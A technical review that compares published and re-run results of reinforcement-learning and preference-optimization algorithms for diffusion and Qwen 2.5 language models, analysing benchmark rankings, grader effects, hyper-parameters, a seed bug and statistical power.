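Like BGPO, d1 and SPG scored far lower on Countdown in DARE than in their own papers. With LLaDA as the backbone and answers of up to 256 tokens, d1 scored 31.3 in its paper and 10.7 in DARE, while SPG scored 70.7 in its paper and 10.1 in DARE. But on GSM8K and MATH, DARE's scores for these two algorithms are within two points of the published ones.

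### What the original papers compared

The original papers compare algorithms with each other less often than one might expect. Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct in *d1* and knew of no earlier work that had applied this kind of RL to a large masked diffusion model. They therefore compared d1 with two baselines that they ran themselves: LLaDA-8B-Instruct without further training, and the same model after supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions. They took the scores of other language models from Dream's developers, who had used different prompts.

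Zhao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, for between 3,800 and 7,700 updates, on rollouts of 256 tokens. With answers of that length, RL raised scores from 76.7 to 79.8 on GSM8K, 32.4 to 37.2 on MATH, 19.5 to 31.3 on Countdown and 6.7 to 12.9 on Sudoku. They use the name d1 for supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, which scored a little higher than RL alone on all four tasks, whereas DARE's d1 column presumably covers only the RL step.

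Coupled-GRPO comes from DiffuCoder, a diffusion model for programming. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that training on about 21,000 samples improved the model by 4.4% on EvalPlus, which adds stricter tests to HumanEval and MBPP. That gain is measured against the starting model and only on code. In DARE, Coupled-GRPO raised Dream's scores on the two code tests by a similar 3.7 and 4.1 points. It lowered LLaDA's score on one test by 1.8 points and raised it on the other by 0.2. All four changes in DARE are small enough to be noise.

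Zhu and colleagues mainly compared VRPO with its starting point, LLaDA, although they also compared the trained model's math scores with those of other diffusion and left-to-right models. They reported gains over LLaDA of 4.7 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on MATH, 3.0 on HumanEval and 1.8 on MBPP, and ran no planning tasks. The HumanEval result reversed when Wang and colleagues tested the released VRPO model and LLaDA with identical decoding. The VRPO model scored lower at all three answer lengths they tried (32.3 against 34.8 at 512 tokens). Neither model had been retrained, so the reversal came from the evaluation alone. However, differences of two or three points on 164 problems are well within chance, so either result may be noise.

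The other three papers do challenge rival algorithms. In the CJ-GRPO paper, Yang and colleagues also started from LLaDA and followed d1's choice of tasks. They object that d1 does not train on the steps the decoder took but optimizes a single denoising step that starts close to the finished answer, a mismatch they say may hurt performance. The d1 paper, by Zhao and colleagues, instead describes a step that starts from a fully masked answer. Yang and colleagues combined CJ-GRPO with a decoding schedule that reveals one token, then two, then four and so on, so a 256-token answer takes 8 steps instead of the usual 128. DARE's planning runs used 128 steps, so they probably tested CJ-GRPO without this schedule.

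Lin and colleagues claim that BGPO clearly beats earlier RL algorithms for diffusion models in math, code and planning.

The SPG paper has the broadest comparison. Wang and colleagues trained LLaDA with SPG and three other algorithms: d1, wd1 (which keeps d1's probability estimate but changes the loss) and UniGRPO (which uses the ELBO). They reran d1 and wd1 with the official code, but wrote their own version of UniGRPO because it had no public code. With answers of 256 tokens, SPG scored higher than the best of the other three by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH, 18.4 on Countdown and 27.0 on Sudoku. On the code tests, the largest margins at that length were 1.9 and 4.7 points.

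The SPG paper's d1 baseline looks fair, since its score of 30.9 on Countdown is close to the 31.3 that Zhao and colleagues had reported. However, the rerun was not fully independent, because d1's first author, Siyan Zhao, also co-wrote the SPG paper.

### Claimed order and order in DARE

Wang and colleagues tested three of DARE's algorithms with LLaDA on all six of DARE's tasks. The table uses their scores for 512-token answers in math and code and for 256-token answers in planning. These lengths match DARE's limits for math and planning, but DARE's limit for code is not known.

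| Task | Order in the SPG paper | Order in DARE | SPG's lead over d1, SPG paper | SPG's lead over d1, DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | SPG, VRPO, d1 | d1, SPG, VRPO | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| MATH | SPG, d1, VRPO | SPG and d1 tied, VRPO | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | SPG, d1, VRPO | VRPO, SPG, d1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| MBPP | SPG, d1, VRPO | VRPO, SPG, d1 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| Countdown | SPG, d1, VRPO | VRPO, d1, SPG | 39.8 | −0.6 |
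| Sudoku | SPG, d1, VRPO | d1, VRPO, SPG | 61.5 | −3.9 |

SPG leads on every test in its own paper, but never outright in DARE. VRPO's rankings in the DARE column deserve little weight because its scores there almost certainly come from other papers. That leaves SPG's claimed lead over d1, which in DARE holds on the two code tests, becomes a tie on MATH and reverses on the other three tests.

Most of these reversals are weak. SPG's lead on GSM8K differs by 3.4 points between the two sources, which is less than two standard errors. The differences on MATH and the code tests are also less than two standard errors. Based on those four tasks alone, a reader could reasonably conclude that SPG and d1 are about equally good and that the SPG paper's results benefited slightly from chance. But the leads of 40 and 60 points on the planning tasks are too large to disappear by chance in the choice of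 test problems.

BGPO and CJ-GRPO also have mixed results against d1 in DARE. With LLaDA, BGPO beats d1 on two of the six tasks (MBPP and Sudoku) and CJ-GRPO beats it on three (GSM8K, MBPP and Countdown). CJ-GRPO's 54-point lead on Countdown fits the argument in its paper, but d1 finished that task below the untrained model, so a large part of the lead is due to d1's failure.

### SPG on Countdown and Sudoku

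In Wang and colleagues' runs with 256-token answers, SPG raised LLaDA's score from 16.8 to 70.7 on Countdown and from 27.7 to 94.0 on Sudoku. In DARE, where the untrained scores are nearly the same, LLaDA scored 10.1 on Countdown and 27.9 on Sudoku after SPG training.

Rollout length, decoding steps and block length are the same in both setups, and neither used a KL penalty, so these can be ruled out. The other settings differ, or Yang and colleagues do not report them for DARE. The last column gives results from Wang and colleagues' own experiments with each setting, averaged over three answer lengths. On that measure, standard SPG scores 69.9 on Countdown and 90.0 on Sudoku.

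| Setting | SPG paper | DARE | Effect of changing it in the SPG paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo samples | 2 | 16 | Countdown rises to 81.8 with 4 samples |
| Masking | Block by block | Not reported | Countdown falls to 62.8 with random masking |
| Tightness of the upper bound, β | 1.5 on Countdown, 1.0 on Sudoku | Not reported | At β = 2, Countdown 69.6, Sudoku 55.2 |
| Solved examples in the Sudoku prompt | 3 | Not reported | No trained comparison |
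| Sudoku puzzles | New split with unseen solutions in the test | d1's test puzzles | Not tested |
| Group size | 6 | 8 | Not tested |
| Training length | 6,000 updates on Countdown, 2,500 on Sudoku | One pass through the data | Not tested |
| Updates per batch of rollouts | 4 | Not reported | Not tested |
| Trained weights and learning rate | Small added set (LoRA), 0.000003 | Not reported | Countdown rises to 77.1 with all weights trained at 0.0000003 |
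| Rollout temperature | 0.9 on Countdown, 0.3 on Sudoku | Not reported | Not tested |
| Numerical precision | 4-bit weights | Not reported | Not tested |
| Rollout software | No special speed-up reported | Fast-dLLM, which reuses earlier computations | Not tested |
| Choice of checkpoint | Best on the test, checked every 100 updates | Not reported | 68.0 and 90.0 when half the test picks the checkpoint and the other half scores it |

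None of the measured settings comes close to explaining the low Countdown score. Wang and colleagues tried SPG with random masking, with looser bounds and without any penalty for bad answers, and no version averaged below 45. Using more samples also seems an unlikely cause, because going from two to four helped. They ran out of memory beyond four, so 16 samples remain untested in their code, but it is hard to see why a more precise estimate would ruin the training.

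SPG's upper bound could well explain DARE's low Sudoku score. The bound is tighter when its parameter β, which is unrelated to the β in GRPO and DPO, is near 1. If SPG uses the upper bound alone for bad answers, instead of the usual mixture, its Sudoku average drops from 86.1 at β = 1 to 29.3 at β = 2, close to DARE's 27.9. An unsuitable β combined with the unmixed loss would therefore be enough to produce DARE's result. The same change in β barely affects Countdown.

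The Sudoku prompt is another possible cause. Wang and colleagues added three solved puzzles because LLaDA scored below 7% without them and produced very few useful rollouts. If DARE left the examples out, SPG may have had little to learn from. Some indirect evidence suggests that DARE included them. Its d1 score of 31.8 is much closer to the 32.5 that d1 reached with examples in Wang and colleagues' rerun than to the 12.9 it reached without them in the original paper. The choice of puzzles is an unlikely cause, because Wang and colleagues made their split to stop models from memorizing solutions, which should make their test harder.

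A score of 27.9 on Sudoku may also be close to chance. The puzzles are four by four, and Zhao and colleagues score them by the share of empty cells filled in correctly, so random digits would score about 25. If DARE scores the puzzles the same way, SPG, Coupled-GRPO and CJ-GRPO all finished near that level, and only BGPO, at 42.6, was far above it. Sudoku training in DARE therefore seems to have gone badly for most algorithms.

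The Countdown results need a different explanation. Coupled-GRPO and CJ-GRPO did well there in the same code, so the basic steps of generating and grading answers evidently work. But d1, SPG and BGPO all ended between 10.0 and 10.7, which is surprisingly close for three algorithms with different losses.

The reward may explain the three models' scores. In Countdown, Zhao and colleagues give 1 point for a correct equation, 0.1 for an equation that uses the right numbers but misses the target, and 0 otherwise. A model that always used the right numbers but never hit the target would average exactly 0.1. If DARE used this reward and reported its average as the score, the three models had learned to use the right numbers but almost never hit the target.

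The arithmetic is consistent with this. DARE uses d1's test, which has 256 Countdown problems. Solving 25, 26, 27 or 28 of them gives 9.8, 10.2, 10.5 or 10.9%, so a single pass could not produce a plain accuracy of 10.0 or 10.7%. Averaging over several passes could produce those figures, so this remains a guess.

It would also explain why the models never recovered. Once every rollout in a group earns 0.1, none is better than the average, so all advantages are zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. Wang and colleagues used the same reward and their models did not get stuck this way, so something else must have caused it in DARE's runs. Whatever the cause, if DARE's models did get stuck at 0.1, the order of d1, SPG and BGPO on Countdown would not show which is best.

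### Fragile algorithm or unsuitable settings

SPG's original result may have depended on its code and tuning, and Wang and colleagues' own experiments give this some support. On Countdown, their UniGRPO averaged 48.2, or 51.2 with SPG's block-by-block masking. SPG averaged 67.1 without the upper bound, the idea that gives the algorithm its name, and 69.9 with it. So the bound added about 3 points, while about 16 came from other differences in how the two algorithms update the model. Such details are easy to lose when moving an algorithm to a new codebase.

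The tuning also favored SPG. Wang and colleagues chose β for each task from three values by test accuracy, but ran d1 and wd1 as their developers instructed. On Sudoku, setting β to 2 would have given SPG an average of 55.2, below UniGRPO's 63.0, reversing their ranking with the same backbone, code and task.

DARE's single set of hyper-parameters may instead have handicapped SPG. SPG has no clipping to limit its updates, so a learning rate that is safe for d1 might be too high for SPG. When Wang and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small added set, they cut the learning rate by a factor of ten. Training all the weights at the original rate could well cause a collapse. DARE's learning rate is unknown, so the published record isn't enough to confirm or rule out this explanation.

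For Countdown, a problem with DARE's settings or code seems the more likely explanation. SPG, d1 and BGPO all improved LLaDA on this task in their own papers, and d1 did so again in Wang and colleagues' rerun, but all three scored below the untrained model in DARE. It would be surprising if all three published gains depended on quirks of their original code. For Sudoku, the evidence is more balanced, because SPG's success there depends on β.

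Both codebases are public, and two more runs per task would do much to settle whether the high scores come from the settings or the code. One would use SPG's released code with DARE's settings, and the other would use DARE's code with SPG's settings. If the settings produce the high scores, DARE's ranking on these tasks mostly reflects its hyper-parameters. If the code does, either the port to DARE has an error or the original code contains something important that the SPG paper leaves out.

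## One model family at four sizes

LLaDA and Dream differ in several ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any single property of the backbone. Li's March 2026 study comes closer by comparing four instruction-tuned models from one family, Qwen 2.5, at 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, with about 240 training runs in one codebase, oxRL. Its main result is that on GSM8K, SimPO ranks last among the five supervised and preference methods at 1.5B (38.7%) but first at 7B (85.8%).

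### Eight algorithms and two kinds of data

Five of the eight algorithms in the main comparison learn from answers that exist before training starts. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in a correct worked solution and never sees a wrong one. DPO and SimPO learn from pairs, and so does IPO. Write $\Delta$ for the quantity that DPO multiplies by $\beta$, which is how much more the training has raised the log-probability of the better answer than that of the worse one. The DPO loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ grows. IPO sets a target instead and penalizes overshooting it:

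$$L_{\text{IPO}}=\Big(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

KTO trains on single answers labeled good or bad instead of on pairs. It raises the probability of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, relative to the reference model.

The other three algorithms, SGRPO, GSPO and CISPO, generate rollouts in groups of four during training. SGRPO is Li's name for GRPO with the usual token-level ratios.

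All runs used the 7,473 training questions of GSM8K, but SFT trained on the benchmark's own solutions, while the preference methods trained on pairs that the models had generated themselves. A 7B model probably writes better answers than a 1.5B model, so if each model generated its own pairs, their quality would rise with model size while the benchmark's solutions stayed the same. SFT could then fall behind the preference methods because of its data rather than its loss function.

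Every algorithm used a learning rate of 0.000001 and batches of eight prompts. Training lasted three epochs of 400 micro-batches each. If a micro-batch holds one prompt, as the listed settings imply, each supervised or preference run made only about 150 updates.

### Scores from 0.5B to 7B

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K under the strict grader, which requires the right number in the right format. A figure after ± is the standard deviation across seeds.

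| Algorithm | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.56 | 31.16 | 10.69 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 33.97 | 54.36 ± 0.59 | 18.35 | 76.42 |
| DPO | 33.97 | 49.08 ± 0.61 | 14.44 ± 2.01 | 83.85 |
| IPO | 34.50 | 52.24 ± 0.22 | – | 81.35 |
| KTO | 33.81 | 51.15 ± 1.77 | 15.31 | 80.21 |
| SimPO | 26.08 | 38.67 ± 1.78 | 6.90 | 85.82 |
| SGRPO | 32.45 | 58.00 ± 0.57 | – | – |
| GSPO | 19.86 | 39.58 | – | – |
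| CISPO | 0.15 | 5.23 | – | – |

Between 1.5B and 7B, nine of the ten pairs among the first five algorithms reverse order. Only IPO and KTO keep their order, so Kendall's tau is −0.8. Two unrelated rankings of five algorithms would give a tau that low or lower about 4% of the time.

Some of these swaps have much better support than others. At 7B, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points, about 1.4 standard errors, so its first place could easily be chance. SFT's last place is more secure, since it trails DPO by 7.4 points, almost five standard errors. At 1.5B, SFT led DPO by 5.3 points, with three runs of each.

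In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same data with six losses and found a ranking similar to the one at 7B. DPO reached 93.5% on GSM8K, while the others, including SFT, reached 87 to 88%. SFT's lead over DPO at small sizes therefore doesn't hold everywhere, although this study can't show whether size is the reason.

No online RL algorithm was run at 3B or 7B, because each such run needed two GPUs. The reversal therefore involves only supervised and preference methods. SGRPO, the winner at 1.5B, was not tested at the sizes where the order changes, so its lead cannot be assumed to hold for larger models. Tan (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that the learning efficiency of RL tends to level off as models grow.

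The evidence for an effect of size also rests on a single large model, because SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at the largest. The four models differ in more than size. The untrained 3B model scores lower than the untrained 0.5B model for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic ability.

### How the grader changes the order

The untrained 3B model's low score comes from the strict grader. It scores 62.93% under the flexible grader, which accepts a number in any format. Li reports both scores for most of the runs. Those for the 1.5B and 3B models come from the original runs, before a correction to the seeds, so they differ slightly from the scores in the main table.

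| Size and algorithm | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, SFT | 54.66 | 55.57 |
| 1.5B, DPO | 51.18 | 49.81 |
| 1.5B, IPO | 52.39 | 52.31 |
| 1.5B, KTO | 51.71 | 51.18 |
| 1.5B, SimPO | 43.44 | 43.06 |
| 3B, untrained | 10.69 | 62.93 |
| 3B, SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 |
| 3B, DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 |
| 3B, SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 |
| 7B, SFT | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| 7B, DPO | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| 7B, IPO | 81.35 | 83.09 |
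| 7B, KTO | 80.21 | 82.49 |
| 7B, SimPO | 85.82 | 80.97 |

At 3B, whether training helped depends on the grader. SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible one by 19. DPO and SimPO lowered the flexible score by 20 and 22 points, and the untrained model has a higher flexible score than every trained 3B model in the table. SFT halved the gap between the two scores mostly by lowering the flexible one, although Li reads the smaller gap as a partial cure for bad formatting.

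At 7B, SimPO ranks fourth of five under the flexible grader, only 0.7 points above SFT. Tau between the 1.5B and 7B rankings becomes −0.2 instead of −0.8. Li names format as the main driver of the reversal, though it may not explain all of SimPO's rise.

The flexible score probably understates SimPO's accuracy, however. The strict grader accepts an answer only if the correct number appears in the expected place. SimPO's strict score is 4.9 points higher than its flexible one, so the flexible grader must have picked out a different number in at least 4.9% of the problems, perhaps because the model often kept writing after its final answer.

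A fairer summary might take the higher of each model's two scores. At 7B, that gives SimPO 85.8, DPO 85.0, IPO 83.1, KTO 82.5 and SFT 80.3. The order matches the strict grader's, but the gap between first and last shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.5, and SimPO and DPO are nearly tied. SFT falls from first to last under both graders, while SimPO rises to first only under the strict one.

The format problem also undermines Li's conclusion that size matters far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's strict score rises by 67.9 points from 3B to 7B when both models are trained in the same way, but its flexible score rises by only 42 points from the original 3B run. The effect of size is still large, but a good part of the 67.9-point rise comes from the 3B model's trouble with the answer format.

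Li also prompted the 0.5B models differently, giving them no solved examples, while the 1.5B and 7B models got eight. In nano-verl's *Algorithm Baselines* (2025), the same untrained 0.5B model scores 36.4% on GSM8K, higher than any trained model of that size in Li's table, and PPO then raises its score to 56.7%. The gains at 0.5B in Li's runs may therefore come largely from abilities that the model already had but Li's test setup didn't bring out.

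### Model size and LoRA

The main comparison also switched from full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, for models up to 3B to LoRA (low-rank adaptation) at 7B. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which takes much less memory and limits how much training can change the model. The reversal might therefore come from LoRA instead of size.

To separate the two, Li trained three of the algorithms at 3B with LoRA as well.

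| Algorithm | 3B, full fine-tuning | 3B, LoRA | 7B, LoRA | 7B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 18.35 | 18.04 | 76.42 | not run |
| DPO | 14.44 | 16.00 | 83.85 | not run |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 6.90 | 85.82 | not run |

LoRA made almost no difference at 3B, and the algorithms' ranking stayed the same. The ranking changed completely between the two LoRA columns. Li concludes that model size causes the reversal and that LoRA alone is not enough to produce it.

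The second half of this conclusion follows from the data, but the first half also assumes that LoRA would make as little difference at 7B as it did at 3B. Only full fine-tuning at 7B could test this, and Li's hardware couldn't handle it. The three completed columns would look the same if full fine-tuning with SimPO pushed a model too far at any size, and LoRA prevented this only in a model with enough ability to benefit. Li grants that the missing runs leave the question partly open, but considers LoRA an unlikely explanation.

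The comparison at 3B is also a weak test of LoRA. Strict scores between 7 and 18% mostly measure whether the model follows the answer format, so LoRA might have changed the model's mathematical ability without much effect on the scores. Both methods used the same learning rate, although LoRA often needs a higher one, as in Wang and colleagues' SPG runs.

Some of the recorded scores and training times deserve a check. SimPO's score at 3B is identical with and without LoRA, and SFT's LoRA score of 18.04% is identical to the one from Li's original full fine-tuning run. Exact ties in two of three comparisons would be unlikely if the training methods really differed. On one GPU, SFT took 12 minutes at 3B and about 330 minutes at 7B, although the larger model has little more than twice as many parameters and the listed number of steps is the same. Moving data in and out of GPU memory might explain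 the extra time, but if the 7B models actually received more training, that could also have caused the reversal.

### The disappearing spread on MATH

Li tested five of the 1.5B models on MATH, without training them on it. SFT scored 27.04, SimPO 26.72, KTO 26.64, SGRPO 26.58 and DPO 26.50. The scores span 0.54 points, compared with 19.3 points for the same five algorithms on GSM8K.

Li describes this as another change of ranking, with SimPO rising from last to second and SGRPO falling from first to fourth. With 5,000 problems, each MATH score has a standard error of 0.6 points, which is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so these results can't be used to rank the algorithms.

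The large differences on GSM8K didn't carry over to harder mathematics or to three general tests of reasoning and common sense. On the general tests, the trained 1.5B models had average scores between 59.01 and 59.48%, compared with 59.30% for the untrained model. Li infers that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. Alternatively, short training on one easy set of questions may leave everything else about the model nearly unchanged, whichever algorithm is used. Testing whether the algorithms differ on MATH would require training on MATH itself.

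### SimPO with a beta of 0.1

Li gave DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO the same $\beta$ of 0.1. This is an ordinary choice for DPO and KTO; Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, tried 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 for both. But they recommend a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, 20 to 25 times Li's value.

The difference arises because SimPO divides by answer length and therefore works with much smaller numbers than DPO and IPO. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, IPO's target for the gap $\Delta$ is 5 over the entire answer. SimPO's margin $\gamma$ was 0.5 in Li's runs, so its target was $\gamma/\beta=5$ per token, or a total of 500 for two answers of 100 tokens each. To reach that target, the tokens of the better answer would have to be about 148 times as probable, on geometric average, as those of the worse one. With the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for Llama-3-Instruct, $\beta=2.5$ and $\gamma=1.4$, the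 factor is 1.75.

SimPO weights each pair by $\sigma(\gamma-\beta a)$, where $a$ is the current gap per token. Training in practice never reaches a factor of 148, so this weight never becomes small. The overall factor $\beta$ in the gradient matters less, because the optimizer largely cancels it.

| Gap per token, $a$ | Weight with Li's settings | Weight with $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
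| 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.03 |

With the recommended settings, a pair stops affecting training once the model clearly prefers the better answer. With Li's settings, the pair continues to affect training almost as strongly as at the start, and SimPO has no reference model to limit this. *ξ-DPO* (2026) also argues, more generally, that SimPO is very sensitive to $\beta$ because $\beta$ determines how strongly it filters out pairs that are already well separated.

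Other sweeps support a higher value too. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends a $\beta$ of 1.0 to 1.5, which is lower than Meng and colleagues recommend but at least ten times Li's. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) starts its search of SimPO's $\beta$ at 0.3. The best margin in that search also depended on the backbone: 1.6 for a Mistral model, 0.8 for a Llama model and 0.4 for an OLMo model. The tuning advice in SimPO's public repository is to set $\gamma$ to 0.25–0.4 times $\beta$, whereas Li's runs set it to five times $\beta$.

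SimPO's last place at small sizes is therefore weak evidence against the algorithm as its developers intended it to be used. The low $\beta$ can't explain the reversal by itself, since it was the same at 7B, where SimPO did best. It may well have hurt SimPO under full fine-tuning but not LoRA, or only in small models, though nobody has tested either idea.

Proper tuning doesn't guarantee good mathematics scores either. Meng and colleagues tuned every method separately and trained on general chat data. On Mistral-Base, SimPO scored 22.2% on GSM8K, close to DPO's 21.8% and far below the 42.2% of ORPO, which adds a supervised loss to the preference loss and ranked first. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO came last of nine methods with 35.3%, and ORPO fell to eighth with 36.9%. Rankings on GSM8K changed with the backbone here as well, although Meng and colleagues chose their settings with chat benchmarks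 in mind.

### The failures of GSPO and CISPO

At 1.5B, GSPO scored 18 points less than SGRPO, and CISPO scored 5.23%, far below the untrained model. Li concludes that it matters a great deal whether an algorithm works with tokens or whole answers. However, Li notes that the GSPO and CISPO scores come from checkpoints after the first of three epochs and doesn't note this for SGRPO, so part of the gap may reflect less training.

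Li lists no clipping range for GSPO. The code may have used 0.2, which is common for GRPO. Zheng and colleagues chose a range several hundred times narrower, which also appears in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. A range as wide as 0.2 might make training unstable, but the 0.5B model ended at 19.86%, almost exactly where it started, which looks more like a failure to learn.

These runs also couldn't show GSPO's main advantage. Zheng and colleagues developed it for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. In the model they trained, about 10% of the experts chosen for a given rollout changed after every update. This made the token-level ratios fluctuate widely, and GRPO could not train without a special fix. The Qwen 2.5 models in Li's study have no experts. oxRL's documentation recommends GSPO for mixture-of-experts models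 and SGRPO for all others.

For CISPO, Li kept the probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. *MiniMax-M1* uses no lower limit and tunes only the upper one. The lower limit could seriously harm training. If a token belongs to a wrong answer and training has already made it very improbable, its ratio is close to zero, so without a lower limit it hardly affects the next update. With a limit of 0.8, the update pushes it down at 80% of full strength however improbable it already is.

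This explanation assumes that Li's code follows MiniMax's formula. The documentation suggests that it does, since it describes the clipped ratio as a fixed weight on the log-probability. But this doesn't match the sentence-level variant in Li's paper, so it is unclear which formula the experiments used.

The 5.23% is weak evidence about CISPO as an algorithm. A software error is at least as likely to explain it as a bad setting. Between 73 and 85% of the ratios fell outside the allowed range, though they should rarely move that far with such a low learning rate. The measured distance from the reference model also came out as "not a number", the result of an invalid calculation. In MiniMax's tests on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model from the same family, CISPO beat both GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 at the same number of steps and matched DAPO with half as many. CISPO has also done well elsewhere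 at large compute.

### Different seeds, identical runs

Li repeated most of the supervised and preference runs with several seeds and later noticed that the results were identical across seeds. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. The seed should have changed the order of the training examples, but PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets this order using its own seed, which defaults to 0, and Li's code never changed it. Everything else in the run was deterministic, so different seeds led to identical weights.

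The bug is easy to miss because a spread of zero looks like the result of a very stable algorithm. Li fixed the bug and retrained the five methods at 1.5B.

| Algorithm | Before the fix | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 |
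| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 |

At 1.5B, SFT ranks first and SimPO last with every seed. The order between them is less certain, since KTO beats IPO by a point on one seed and trails it by three on another. The original runs used a single data order, which overstated SimPO's score by almost 5 points and DPO's by 2.

The 3B model has fewer reruns, with two scores for DPO (16.45 and 12.43) and one each for SFT, KTO and SimPO. The DPO and SimPO scores for seed 42 equal the scores from before the fix, which didn't happen at 1.5B, so these may be the old runs relabeled. Li writes that SimPO stays below the untrained model regardless of the seed, but the table of reruns has only one SimPO run at this size.

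The two seeds at 7B gave identical scores because of the bug, and Li reports no reruns at that size, so every 7B result amounts to a single run. If results at 7B vary between seeds by 1 or 2 points, as several do at 1.5B, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO is very weak evidence that it is better. SFT scored 7 points below DPO and would probably still trail it.

### Twenty variants of DPO

In a separate experiment, Li trained 20 preference methods, including DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO and many less common ones, at 1.5B with five seeds each. None significantly beat DPO, which averaged 49.76%. ORPO scored highest at 53.89%, followed by DPOP, a version of DPO that guards against a falling probability for the better answer, at 53.62%. SimPO scored lowest at 38.23% and was the only method that differed significantly from DPO. Li advises practitioners to use plain DPO because changing the loss gains only about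 one point.

That advice depends on how small a difference the experiment could detect. Among 19 comparisons at the usual 5% level, about one will probably appear "significant" by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, so here a result counts as significant only if its p-value is below $0.05/19=0.0026$. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

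DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points across the five seeds. If the other method varies about as much, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $2.27\times\sqrt{2/5}=1.44$ points. With so few runs, a difference must be 4.30 times its standard error to reach the corrected threshold, so the smallest difference that could count as significant is

$$D_{\min}=4.30\times1.44\approx6.2\ \text{points}.$$

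If a method is truly 6.2 points better, its measured lead would still fall below the threshold about half the time. A real advantage has to be about 7.7 points for the design to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Li states that the design has an 80% chance of detecting differences of 1.0 point or more, but with this much variation between runs, that would take roughly 150 seeds per method.

ORPO's 4.1-point lead over DPO had no realistic chance of reaching significance after correction for multiple comparisons, although its p-value of 0.013 would have been significant in a single comparison. DPOP's 3.9-point lead has a p-value of 0.019. Since these are the best of 19 results, some of their advantage is probably luck. But the experiment can't rule out that several variants are 3 or 4 points better than DPO, a much larger difference than the one point that Li attributes to the choice of loss.

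Much smaller differences could reach significance if scores varied less between seeds. In the corrected main runs, DPO had a standard deviation of only 0.61, at which differences of about 1.7 points could reach significance with five seeds. It is hard to say which figure to trust, because 12 of the 20 methods ended training with exactly the same loss on all five seeds, a sign of the sampler bug. Identical training and deterministic decoding should give identical scores, yet all 20 methods show a spread of at least 0.6 points. Li doesn't explain the source of this spread. If it arose outside training, the five runs of a method with identical losses are not independent repetitions.

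Another reason to doubt the results is that SimPO's listed $\beta$ of 0.1 is not its published value, although Li says that each variant used its published defaults and that tuning would be unlikely to change the outcome. SimPO's score here is within half a point of its score in the main comparison, so it probably ran with the same settings in both. AlphaPO, which generalizes SimPO, came second to last and may also have run with settings other than its published defaults.

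A larger experiment would be affordable. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours of training, so running 150 seeds for each of the 20 methods would take about 900. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $2,700, excluding the cost of testing the models.

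## Why the backbone model can change which algorithm wins

Rankings change with the backbone in both the DARE comparison and Li's runs, but neither includes an explanation. Part of the reason is that GRPO and its relatives learn only from reward differences within a group of rollouts, and how often the rewards differ depends on how well the backbone already does on the training questions.

A backbone can change how much every algorithm gains without changing which one gains most. If GRPO adds 20 points and RLOO adds 18 on one model, but GRPO adds 2 and RLOO adds 1 on another, the gains are very different but the ranking is the same. Plenty of evidence shows that gains differ between backbones, but most of the experiments below used only one algorithm, so they can't show whether rankings change.

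### When a group of rollouts carries a signal

Suppose a backbone answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the reward is 1 or 0, and the $G$ rollouts in a group are independent. All of them are right with probability $p^G$ and all wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$. In both cases every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update. The probability of a mixed group, which does carry a signal, is

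$$m=1-p^G-(1-p)^G .$$

| Success rate $p$ | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=16$ | Mixed groups, $G=64$ | Groups sampled per mixed group, $G=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 15% | 28% | 73% | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% | 3.0 |
| 0.20 | 83% | 97% | 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 56% | 96% | 3.0 |

This applies to GRPO, Dr. GRPO and RLOO, but not to PPO. If PPO's value model predicts a reward of 0.1 and all eight answers are wrong, each answer still gets a small negative advantage.

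DAPO discards groups whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, and samples other prompts until the batch is full. With a batch of 512 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt, a backbone that solves each question 2% of the time gives GRPO about 76 mixed groups and DAPO 512. If the backbone solves each question half the time, the numbers are 508 and 512, so filtering barely changes the batch.

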